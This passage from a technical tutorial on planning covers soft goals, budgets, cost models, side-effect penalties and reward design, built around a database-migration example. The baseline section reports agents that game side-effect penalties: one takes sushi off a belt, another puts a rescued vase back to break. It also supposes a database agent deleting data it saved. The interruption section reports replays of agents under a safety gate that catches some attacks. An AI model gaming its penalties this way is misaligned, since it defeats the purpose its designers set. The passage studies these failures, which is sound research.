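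The new actions are bookkeeping, and the agent carries out only the part of the plan before "end". In the database example, the compiled direct plan is to move the database (€10), "end" (€0), forgo the copy (€25) and collect the freed server (€0), for a total cost of €35.

| Plan | Action cost | Cost of forgone goals | Compiled cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move | 10 | 25 | 35 | 2 |
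| Backup first | 30 | 12 | 42 | −5 |
| Both soft goals | 36 | 0 | 36 | 1 |

In each row, the compiled cost and the net benefit add up to 37, the total utility of the two soft goals. This is true in general. Let π be a plan for the original problem and π′ the same plan followed by "end" and the right "collect" and "forgo" actions. Only the "forgo" actions add to the cost, so

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over the soft goals that π misses.

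The utility of the missed goals is the utility of all soft goals minus that of the achieved ones. Substituting this gives

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over all soft goals − Σ u(p) over the achieved ones = Σ u(p) over all soft goals − u(π).

The first term is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest compiled cost has the highest net benefit, and both measures rank any two plans the same way. Every original plan has such an extension, so none is lost, and cutting a compiled plan off at "end" always leaves a valid original plan.

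The planner could still waste time trying different orders of the "collect" and "forgo" bookkeeping actions. Ten soft goals allow more than 3.6 million orders, all with the same total cost, so Keyder and Geffner fix one order in advance.

The method extends to combinations of facts and to penalties. Suppose the company wants to charge a plan €10 if it leaves customer data on an old server that is still running. Replacing this penalty with a €10 reward for every plan that avoids the situation raises all net benefits by €10, so the ranking stays the same. The reward is an ordinary soft goal, and the compilation can remove it like any other.

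### Compiled problems in practice

Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, where planners had 30 minutes per problem to find a plan with the highest possible net benefit. Gamer, the best planner with built-in support for soft goals, had solved 71. A version of HSP* that handled only action costs solved 78 of the compiled problems.

Some of that lead reflects weaknesses in the planners of the time. The version of HSP* with built-in soft goals solved only 49 problems because it computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals. It also used a different search algorithm. A third planner, MIPS-XXL, solved slightly fewer problems with the compilation (50) than without it (55).

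The difference was larger when planners had to find good plans without proving them optimal. The cost-based planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 problems according to the paper's table and 98 according to its text. The best planner with built-in support did so on 34.

Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, when their planner did better with built-in support for soft goals than with an earlier version of the compilation. Keyder and Geffner attributed this result to a poor cost estimate, which led the planner to give up every soft goal, and to the earlier version's lack of a fixed order for the bookkeeping actions.

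Later tests did not clearly favour compilation. In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) compared planners by a score that gives up to one point per problem, depending on how close a plan comes to the best known one. On soft goals alone, LPRPG-P, a planner that supports preferences directly, scored 70.5, and the best cost-based planner scored 68.2. The proof guarantees that the best plan for the compiled problem is also best for the original, but not that a planner will find it quickly.

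One difficulty is that a compiled plan incurs the cost of missed soft goals only at the end. A partial plan that has already made a soft goal impossible appears to have the same cost as one that can still achieve it, unless the planner's estimate of the remaining cost reflects the difference.

### Compiling preferences about the whole plan

Keyder and Geffner's method checks only the final state, which doesn't show whether the agent made the backup before or after the move. Percassi and Gerevini solve this by making the actions record what has happened. For the preference "a copy exists before the database reaches the new server", making a copy adds the fact "copy seen". The move adds the fact "violated" if "copy seen" is not yet true. When the plan ends, the "collect" action can be used only if the preference is not violated. If it is violated, the "forgo" action adds the preference's weight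 to the plan's cost.

On preferences of this type, the best cost-based planner scored 75.6 and LPRPG-P scored 45.1. On "always" preferences, the scores were 88.9 and 52.5. Compilation therefore had a clear advantage for conditions on the course of a plan, but not for plain soft goals.

A more general method uses automata, which Rahmani and colleagues' planning method also uses to track the relevant history. In *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning*, Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel translate each preference into an automaton and let every action update its state. A final action then adds a penalty for each preference whose automaton does not end in an accepting state. They show that for plain soft goals this amounts to the "collect" and "forgo" scheme. The method covers more kinds of preference than PDDL3's operators, but in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential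 in the length of the formula.

To warn the planner earlier, Wright and colleagues also tried a version in which an action that violates a preference incurs the penalty at once, and a later action that repairs the violation cancels the penalty with a negative cost. The total is still correct, but few planners accept negative costs. When they shifted all the costs up to avoid negative values, the plan incurred another penalty at every step on which a preference remained unmet. In problems without hard goals, the lowest-cost plan was then to do nothing, because any attempt to satisfy a preference took several steps and each one added a penalty.

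Translation can be quick if the automata stay small. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) compiles conditions on the order of events for robot planning, and each added condition took about 30 to 80 milliseconds. The planner spent more time listing all the concrete actions that its general action descriptions allow.

### Oversubscription planning

Net benefit subtracts action costs from goal values, so both must be in the same unit. A company may know how much it can spend but be unable to say how many euros a free server is worth. Oversubscription planning doesn't need that conversion, because it looks for the plan with the highest total goal value whose cost stays within a budget. Katz and Mirkis draw this distinction in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, though some researchers have used both names for the same problem.

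If the two soft goals keep their values of 25 and 12, now as points instead of euros, the best plan depends on the budget:

| Budget | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| €10 to under €30 | direct move | 12 |
| €30 to under €36 | backup first | 25 |
| €36 or more | both soft goals | 37 |

With a budget of €32, the planner chooses the backup plan, which has the lowest net benefit of the three, because it assigns no value to unspent money. This describes the company's preferences poorly if the company could use the money elsewhere. It fits better when the resource has no other use, such as the charge in a robot's battery on its last trip of the day.

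A planner with a budget of €100 may choose a €90 plan over a €36 plan that achieves the same goals, because it rates them as equally good. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) therefore also defines the cheapest utility-optimal plan, the least expensive of those with the highest utility.

Budgets can make planning harder. Suppose each goal needs one action of its own and no action affects another goal. To maximize net benefit, the planner can consider each goal separately and achieve those worth more than they cost. Under a budget, the planner has to find the most valuable combination of goals that fits. This is the knapsack problem, and Katz and Mirkis use it to prove that oversubscription planning is NP-complete even in this simple case, although a standard method solves it quickly when the budget is a small whole number. Without restrictions on the problem,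 net-benefit planning and oversubscription planning are both PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

Oversubscription planning still needs values that make goals comparable. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) also drops these values, on the assumption that users' preferences over soft goals are hard to elicit and do not fit a utility function. Instead, the user explores which goals are compatible. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025), queries about the whole set of possible plans can determine which soft goals are achievable and the largest set achievable together. With a budget of €32, such a tool could show that the company can have the copy or the free server but not both, and the managers would then choose.

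Budgets may also change after someone has approved a plan. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study how to fit an existing plan to a new budget by deleting actions, without adding or reordering any. They give the example of space operators, who may prefer skipping a task to uploading an unverified command sequence. If the company had approved the €36 plan and then cut the budget to €32, the agent could drop the transfer to archive storage and keep the rest.

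An agent that has to cut a plan can't always keep the most valuable goals, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. In an example from Del Toro and colleagues, the first action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1, and the second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2 but requires the result of the first. With a budget of 10, the agent can keep only the first action and achieve the less valuable goal. Del Toro and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete. In their tests, integer linear programming, a general method for optimizing yes-or-no choices under linear limits, did better than an oversubscription planner.

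### Deadlines and partly met goals

Each soft goal described so far is either met or missed. Gerevini and Long left degrees of satisfaction out of the first version of PDDL3, so a plan that misses a deadline by a minute gets the same penalty as one that misses it by a day. A user can partly make the penalty depend on the delay by stating several deadlines with a penalty for each, so that the total rises in steps as the plan runs later.

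Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, had already developed a richer model for planning under uncertainty. They first asked when maximizing the probability of reaching a goal also maximizes expected utility. This holds for all plans only if the utility function has just two values, one for every outcome that meets the goal and a lower one for every outcome that does not. Maximizing the probability of success is therefore not enough for an agent that also cares about lateness, partial success or fuel.

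In their model, each goal G has its own utility function, which can take values between complete failure and complete success. For a goal with a deadline, the simplest form is

U_G = Σ kᵢ · u(aᵢ), summed over the time steps i from the deadline to the point after which success has no value.

Here aᵢ is what the agent achieves at step i, u(aᵢ) is how good that is, and the weight kᵢ is how much step i counts. In one example, an agent has to deliver tomatoes within 40 one-minute steps. The weights fall evenly from 40/820 for the first minute to 1/820 for the last, and delivering x tons has a utility of 10x. Delivering two tons in the first minute has a weighted utility of 20 × 40/820, or about 0.976. Delivering them a minute later reduces this to about 0.951.

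The model can weight such values by their probabilities. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and otherwise delivers one ton in each of the first two minutes. Another has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and otherwise delivers both in the second. Their expected utilities are about 0.970 and 0.961, so the first plan is slightly better.

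Goals without a natural quantity can also be partly met. If the goal is to put block B on a red block, the user might assign a utility of 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 0 if it is not on any block.

### Goals that are worth little apart

Haddawy and Hanks rank whole plans by combining the utility of each goal with a utility for the resources used. In the simplest case, the combination is a weighted sum. Net benefit is also a sum, so it is correct only if the value of one goal does not depend on whether the plan achieves the others.

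Their counterexample is a truck that has to be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. A truck that is only fuelled, or only loaded, is of little use. Suppose either condition alone is worth 0 and both together are worth 1. If utilities are summed, each condition must have a utility of 0, so the two together would also be worth 0 instead of 1.

A choice between two lotteries can detect the problem. The first lottery gives an even chance of a truck that is both fuelled and loaded or one that is neither. The second gives an even chance of a truck that is only fuelled or one that is only loaded. Each lottery gives a 50% chance of fuel and a 50% chance of a load, so any additive utility function rates them as equally good. Anyone who needs to drive the load somewhere will choose the first, because the second never produces a truck with both.

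The same thing could happen to the company. Suppose the second copy of its database is encrypted and useless without a key. If the company splits the €25 into €12.50 for keeping the copy and €12.50 for keeping the key, a planner will store the key whenever that costs less than €12.50, even if it makes no copy.

Haddawy and Hanks recommend treating such conditions as parts of a single goal. In PDDL3, the company can write one preference for "copy and key" with a weight of 25. Keyder and Geffner's compilation accepts combinations of facts, so it can handle this preference. In the opposite case, where a second copy is worth €25 and a third adds only €5, the company can likewise give each of the two a value of €25 and charge a €20 penalty for having both.

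A conflict between goals does not by itself make it wrong to add their values. Haddawy and Hanks mention a truck that should be clean and should also be at a depot reachable only by a muddy road. The agent may be unable to achieve both goals, but each can still be worth the same with or without the other. In the database example, the copy at first occupies the old server. The extra €6 in the cost of the third plan accounts for this, so the values of 25 and 12 can stay as they are.

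A sum with enough terms for combinations can represent any utility function over a finite set of conditions. But ten conditions have 1,023 possible combinations, and nobody will want to assign a value to each, so in practice the company has to decide which few conditions to value jointly. The planner cannot infer this, because separate preferences for a copy and a key don't indicate that one is useless without the other.

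## What the cost model must contain

So far the database example has included only the costs of moves, backups and lost data. An agent's actions can also cause delay, take up people's time and do other damage. A cost model accounts for everything the actions use up or damage, in comparable units.

A planner treats any cost that the model omits as zero. Under the rules for the 2008 planning competition, IPC-2008, a plan's total cost starts at 0 and rises only when an action's description contains an instruction to increase it. An action without such an instruction adds nothing to the total, whether the modeller judged it harmless or never thought about it.

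Omitting a small cost can reverse a choice. The direct move has an expected cost of €26 and the backup plan €30.80. If an administrator has to approve any move without a backup, and approval takes five minutes at €60 an hour, the direct move costs €5 more. Its expected cost is then €31, which makes the backup plan cheaper by 20 cents.

Another drawback of zero-cost actions is that the lowest-cost plan may contain any number of useless ones. In *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, Aghighi and Bäckström also raise the possibility that such actions make planning itself harder. Even a careful modeller will leave some things out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider incomplete models inevitable because precise modelling has practical limits.

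### Money, computation and delay

Money is the easiest cost to measure, since there is usually a bill. For an agent based on a language model, the bill includes computation, which providers typically price per token. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

A common mistake is to count money already spent. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work midway, treats tokens and elapsed time as sunk costs and leaves them out of decisions about undoing an action. Suppose the agent has paid €20 for a backup and then learns that the move will cost €15 instead of €10. The €20 is spent whatever the agent does next, so only the remaining costs should affect its decision.

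The cost model needs a price for each hour of delay. The IPC-2008 rules let a modeller minimize a weighted sum of total cost and total time, so a weight of 2 could mean that each hour costs €2. When actions overlap, the elapsed time is less than the sum of their durations. If a three-hour backup runs while the agent spends two hours preparing the new server, the company waits three hours but pays for five hours of machine time. A fixed price per hour gives an hour offline at noon the same cost as an hour offline at 4 a.m. It also cannot represent a deadline, which Haddawy and Hanks's time-dependent weights can.

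### Interrupting a person

Interruptions are easy to count. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed 2,158 recorded runs of tool-using agents and counted the calls at which a safety gate would have stopped to ask a person. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At €5 per question, that is almost €8 per run, a little less than the price of a direct move.

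A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes data, would have asked 1,895 questions, nine fewer than the gate. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and its action was identifiable. The gate would have stopped that action in all 29 runs and the simpler rule in 18, but all 11 additional cases depend on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. The replay also kept counting after calls that a person might have refused, so the real number of questions could differ.

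The cost of an interruption is harder to estimate. Counting only five minutes of the administrator's wages leaves out the time they need to get back to other work and the delay while the agent waits. The cost also depends on earlier questions. Ten requests in one message may take less time than ten spread over a day, and an administrator who gets too many may start approving them unread, in which case the company still pays for the administrator's time but the questions no longer protect it.

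### The cost of planning itself

Working out a plan uses resources too. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, study language-model agents that can either write a new plan at each step or continue with the old one. The benefit of a new plan, which they call the planning advantage, is the expected improvement in future reward:

A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)],

where V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows that plan from its current situation. The agent should replan only if this exceeds the cost of planning:

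C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost is a price per token times the length of the plan. The latency cost is the cost of the time spent planning. It was practically zero in their experiments, because the games waited for the agent. The noise term represents the instability that comes from changing plans too often:

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning does no harm under this formula if every plan is perfect, and does more harm the worse the plans are. Paglieri and colleagues do not calculate this term or the planning advantage during training. They train the agent on its task reward minus a token cost, on the assumption that instability will show up as a lower reward.

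Their main test was Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements. They compared Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), without further training, to the smaller Llama 3.1 (8 billion), which they trained by reinforcement learning, in some cases after showing it 1,024 example games.

| Model | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
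| 70B, no further training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no further training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples first | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples first | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the large model, planning every four steps earned 0.036 more reward than never planning and used 10,951 more tokens. That is worthwhile only if the extra reward is worth more than the extra tokens cost. If a reward of 1 were worth €100, the gain would be worth €3.60, and planning would be worthwhile as long as a thousand tokens cost less than about €0.33. Planning at every step is worse than planning every four steps at any token price, because it uses more tokens and earns less reward.

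Paglieri and colleagues attribute this loss partly to instability. In a second task, finding a path through a partly visible graph, the agent that planned at every step went back to the node it had just left more often than any other agent. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so too little planning can cause erratic behaviour too. The best planning frequency also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the graph task the more it planned, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need plans.

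The trained 8B model scored 0.387 and the 70B model 0.379, a difference too small to mean much, but the 8B model generated 85% fewer tokens. That comparison leaves out the cost of training, which in most experiments took one to two days on eight H100 processors. A company would have to spread this cost over all the tasks it expects the agent to do.

Penalizing planning can also backfire. In early experiments, penalties for frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions often led agents to stop planning altogether. In a separate test, penalties of 0.001 or 0.005 per token made plans rarer and shorter but hardly affected the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that agents with enough training no longer need to write out as much of their reasoning.

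### Damage that can and cannot be undone

If the agent can undo some damage, the cost is the repair itself, the losses until it is finished, and anything it fails to restore. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Grigorev's deleted database did not meet the second condition because he needed Amazon's staff to restore it, so his costs included the wait for them.

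Restoring an earlier state can itself do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered the original text but lost a later edit by someone else. In a test with the database program SQLite, removing a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also deleted a row added since. The cost of undoing an action can therefore grow with time. For example, restoring a week-old backup of the customer database loses that week's orders.

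The cost model must price irreversible damage by what the owner would pay to avoid it, because there is no repair bill. Cost also helps determine which damage is irreversible, since *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively expensive.

Some safety systems score how recoverable an action is instead of pricing the damage. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each step of a plan for undoing an action a score between 0 and 1:

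- exact undo: w, the confidence of the person who described the action that the description is right
- compensation at a loss, such as a cancellation fee: w · (1 − loss weight)
- irreversible: 0

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks an action that scores below 0.80. This is reasonable for a gate, because one irreversible step is enough to prevent recovery, but it would be misleading as a measure of cost. Ten bookings that the agent can cancel for a fee score the same as one, though the company would pay ten fees to cancel them. A score of 0.8 can mean either that recovery is certain but with a 20% loss, or that the modeller is 80% confident of an exact undo. Permanently deleting an unimportant log and permanently deleting the customer database both score 0.

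A company that doesn't want to assign a cost to a disaster can instead forbid plans that lead to it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, such as "no copy of the data exists". This works when actions have predictable results. In the database example, both plans have some chance of losing the data, so a ban on any chance of loss would rule out both.

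### Side effects

It is impractical to explicitly penalize every bad effect of an action, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) says, so researchers have looked for general penalties that don't require listing those effects in advance.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a side effect as any change a plan makes that is not part of the goal. The simplest penalty is the number of facts that a plan changes in this way. Suppose the model of the database has three facts: the old server holds the database, the new server holds it, and a copy exists. At first only the first is true, and the goal is to make the second true. The direct move has one side effect, because the old server no longer holds the database. The backup plan has two, because it also creates a copy.

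This penalty therefore discourages backups. It also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the model includes the fact "the old server is free", the direct move changes that fact too, and the two plans tie.

A planner can minimize this count with the methods for soft goals. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, an earlier version of the work, Klassen and McIlraith set all action costs to zero and turn each fact that the plan should leave alone into a soft goal worth 1. Keyder and Geffner's compilation then removes the soft goals. This method checks only the final state, so it counts no side effect if an agent opens a firewall during the move and closes it afterwards. Klassen and McIlraith also define a version that adds up the changes after every step, but they leave computing it to future work.

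Klassen and colleagues' second kind of penalty is for harm to others. It takes a list of goals that other agents may want to pursue later, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that the plan makes unreachable. In their example, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals and scores 3 when each goal has a weight of 1. The truck can also clean as many as three squares on the way. A plan that does this leaves the tree and the fountain reachable and scores 1.

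However, the raccoon has to take a new route to the fountain. If the penalty counts the animals' existing plans instead of their goals, the cleaner plan scores 2. This stricter count makes sense when replanning takes the others a lot of effort, or when they may not find out in time that their usual route no longer works.

The weights can represent the importance of each goal or the probability that it will be the next one someone pursues. With probabilities, the plan with the lowest score has the lowest chance of obstructing the next agent. Either way, the modeller has to know which goals matter. A penalty on changed facts doesn't require this knowledge, but it misses any damage that the model has no fact for. For example, it doesn't penalize breaking a vase if no fact in the model represents whether the vase is intact.

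### What the baseline decides

A penalty for change has to compare the world with something. In classical planning, where only the agent changes anything, the initial state is a natural baseline. Elsewhere this choice can create bad incentives, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show for agents trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent's reward is

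r − β · d(current state, baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures the deviation from the baseline and β sets how much the deviation counts.

If the baseline is the initial state, the agent has an incentive to stop others from changing things. In one test environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt because eating it is irreversible. An agent moving a customer database could have a similar reason to block new orders.

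Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Orders would have come in anyway, so the agent has no reason to block them. But with this baseline, the agent may undo its own good work. In a second environment, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent that rescued a database from a server due to be wiped could similarly reduce its penalty by deleting the data afterwards.

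Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline that replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. The agent then receives the penalty for an action once, at the same time as the reward, so it gains nothing by later reversing a good action. To catch delayed damage, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight, they compare what would happen over time from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

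The measure of deviation matters too. If d is simply whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, and breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead take the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where S is the set of states, the sum covers every state s in it, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x. Take two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach two, and d = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and d = 0.75.

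The second vase adds only half as much as the first, and a tenth would add about 0.001. The measure therefore rises with the damage, but not in proportion to the number of broken vases, so an owner who values every vase equally would want a different measure. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a related method that penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue randomly generated goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes rewarding the agent for staying able to do future tasks.

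### Units and labels

The modeller can add up a count of changed facts, an hour's delay and a €20 bill only by setting exchange rates between them. The constant β is such a rate. If the task reward is in euros and d runs from 0 to 1, β is the amount in euros that the company would give up to avoid the maximum deviation.

A common unit also makes it easier to notice double counting. The net-benefit calculation already included €15.20 for protection against loss in the value of a second copy. If the model also subtracts each plan's expected loss, the modeller has to reduce the copy's value by that amount. The direct move is then still €1 better than the plan that achieves both soft goals. If the modeller forgets the reduction, the other plan appears to be €14.20 better.

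Many organizations use labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead of amounts, and code them as 0, 1 and 2 to add them up. But the labels are only ordinal, so 0, 1 and 5 would represent them equally well.

| | Money | Delay | Load on old server | Risk to data | Sum with 0, 1, 2 | Sum with 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move | low | low | low | high | 2 | 5 |
| Backup first | medium | medium | medium | low | 3 | 3 |

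The direct move has the lower total with the first coding and the backup plan with the second.

Under any coding, one plan's total is no higher than another's if the first has no more "high" labels and no more labels that are at least "medium". Here the direct move has more "high" labels and the backup plan has more that are at least "medium", so the labels do not determine which is better. As with the labels for Claire's dinner, this test requires "high" to be equally bad in every column. The company can check that if it defines each label as a range in euros.

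### Costs that depend on the state

Adding up fixed action costs is correct only if each action costs the same whenever the agent takes it. *Planning with State-Dependent Action Costs* (Mattmüller and Geißer, 2016) gives the counterexample of flying to London, where the cost depends on where the plane is. The database move could work the same way. If the move costs €1 per gigabyte and the database has 10 gigabytes, deleting 4 gigabytes of old logs first would reduce the cost of the move from €10 to €6.

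The planning language can express some of this. The IPC-2008 rules allow an action to increase the total cost several times, and some increases can be conditional, although the competition problems did not use this option.

Damage often depends on what else has happened. If there are two copies of the data, deleting one may cost almost nothing, while deleting the other as well costs €800. No fixed price per deletion gives the right total for both cases, but the model can record how many copies remain and charge €800 for deleting the last one. If the cost depends on something that the state does not record, such as how many questions the administrator has answered today, the modeller can add a fact or a counter for it. This makes the model larger, so it is worth doing only where it could change the plan.

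### How exact the figures must be

A company may have no precise idea of what losing its data would cost. To choose a plan, it needs only to know whether the cost is above or below the point at which the two plans are equally expensive. If L is the cost of a loss, that point is where

10 + 0.02 L = 30 + 0.001 L, so L = 20 / 0.019 ≈ €1,053.

The direct move has the lower expected cost if the loss is below this figure, and the backup plan does if it is above. Managers who put the loss somewhere between €2,000 and €50,000 can choose the backup without a more precise estimate. If their range is €500 to €5,000, they need a better estimate, or they can compare what each mistake would cost. Choosing the backup costs an average of €10.50 too much if the loss is €500, while choosing the direct move costs an average of €75 too much if the loss is €5,000.

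The threshold depends on the other figures, which are also estimates. For a direct move with a chance p of losing the data, it is 20 / (p − 0.001):

| Chance of loss in a direct move | Backup is cheaper if a loss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | €2,222 |
| 2% | €1,053 |
| 3% | €690 |
| 5% | €408 |

With a loss of €800, the backup becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of loss from a direct move exceeds 2.6%. The chance of loss after a backup matters less. If it were zero instead of 0.1%, the size of loss that justifies a backup would fall only from €1,053 to €1,000. The company should therefore estimate the risk of the direct move before refining its estimate of the risk after a backup.

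The same calculation can show whether an omitted cost matters. An approval that adds €5 to the direct move lowers the threshold to 15 / 0.019, or about €789, which is just below the €800 in the example. A company that cares about factors besides average cost may want the backup at an even lower threshold.

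## Turning preferences into a reward function

A company that has assigned values to its agent's actions can use those values as rewards, with one number for each step. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning algorithms need the objective in this form. Many preferences are easy to express this way, but others can't be expressed by any set of rewards for individual steps.

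### Rewards and the Bellman equation

The standard setting is the MDP, which Rahmani and colleagues used with an ordering of goals instead of rewards. With rewards, it consists of states, actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a reward Markov, because it depends only on the current step and not on anything earlier. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

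R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rᵢ is the reward i steps after the start, and the value of a policy is its expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) accordingly treats a reward function and a discount factor as a preference ordering over probability distributions of trajectories, which are lotteries with whole courses of events as prizes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also treats the designer's reward function as uncertain and averages over the possibilities.

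Let V(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)], where the sum covers every possible next state s′.

The equation turns a long plan into a series of one-step choices, which a planner can work out backwards from the end. In the database example, with costs as negative rewards and γ = 1, an agent that already has a copy can only move the database, for a value of −10 − 0.001 × 800 = −10.80. An agent without a copy has two options:

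- move now: −10 − 0.02 × 800 = −26
- back up, then move: −20 + γ × (−10.80) = −30.80

The direct move wins, as it did when we compared expected costs.

A discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite when a process never ends. If a company makes one direct move a week forever, its expected cost is infinite at γ = 1 but 26 / (1 − 0.9) = €260 at γ = 0.9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that an undiscounted sum can produce the same effect if the process has a 10% chance of ending after each step. Discounting can also change the agent's choice. At γ = 0.5, backing up first has a value of −25.40 and beats the direct move, but only because discounting halves the cost of the later step.

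### From whole histories to single steps

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward can capture all goals and purposes, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows which preferences make it true.

If each complete history counts as an outcome, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a utility function u over histories. Rewards for single steps are then easy to define. The reward for step t after history h is the change in utility,

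r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h),

and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward depends on everything that happened earlier, so someone has to remember it all. With ten possible events per step, there are already a million histories of six steps, each with its own utility. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) stays at this level. It gives a person's value for each whole trajectory and does not assume that the value splits into step rewards.

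Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom of memorylessness, under which the past makes no difference to which of two futures is better. Write t·A for step t followed by a lottery A over later histories. Then A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B. Together with the other four axioms, this gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where m(t) is positive and the empty history has a utility of 0. The formula follows from the fact that a cardinal utility is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. Futures have the same order with t in front as without it, so u(t·h) must equal a·u(h) + b for some positive a. The number b is the reward r(t), and a is a multiplier m(t) on everything that comes later. The company now needs two numbers per step instead of one per history. As long as every policy has a well-defined value, one of the best policies depends only on the current state.

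To see what the multiplier does, suppose the agent can sign a contract that doubles all later costs. The cheaper of two later plans is still cheaper after signing, so the preferences are memoryless. But no fixed reward for signing can represent the doubling, because the added cost depends on what the agent does afterwards.

Bowling and colleagues allow only multipliers between 0 and 1. Under their axiom of temporal indifference, the advantage of A over B shrinks by a factor γ(t) when step t comes first. An ordering contains no sizes of advantages, so they express this as indifference between two lotteries:

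[1/(1+γ(t)): t·A, γ(t)/(1+γ(t)): B] ∼ [1/(1+γ(t)): t·B, γ(t)/(1+γ(t)): A].

They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four if and only if there are Markov rewards with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h). The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step. If it is a constant below 1, u is the usual discounted sum of rewards.

For a plain sum, γ(t) has to be 1 at every step, and the outcomes of the database example show how demanding that is. Suppose a coin toss decides between a safe move (outcome A, €10) and a move that loses the data (outcome C, €810). The agent has to add a €20 backup to one of the two histories, which turns A into B or C into D. A plain sum requires the company not to care which:

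[½: B, ½: C] ∼ [½: A, ½: D].

Both lotteries cost €420 on average, but a company that dreads large bills may prefer the one on the left, in which it never pays €830. A plain sum of step rewards cannot represent that preference, because it requires the company to be indifferent between the two lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state this requirement as a separate axiom, additivity.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history |
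|---|---|
| none | any number for each history |
| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) · u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| temporal indifference | r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| only the start and end states matter | φ(end) − φ(start) |

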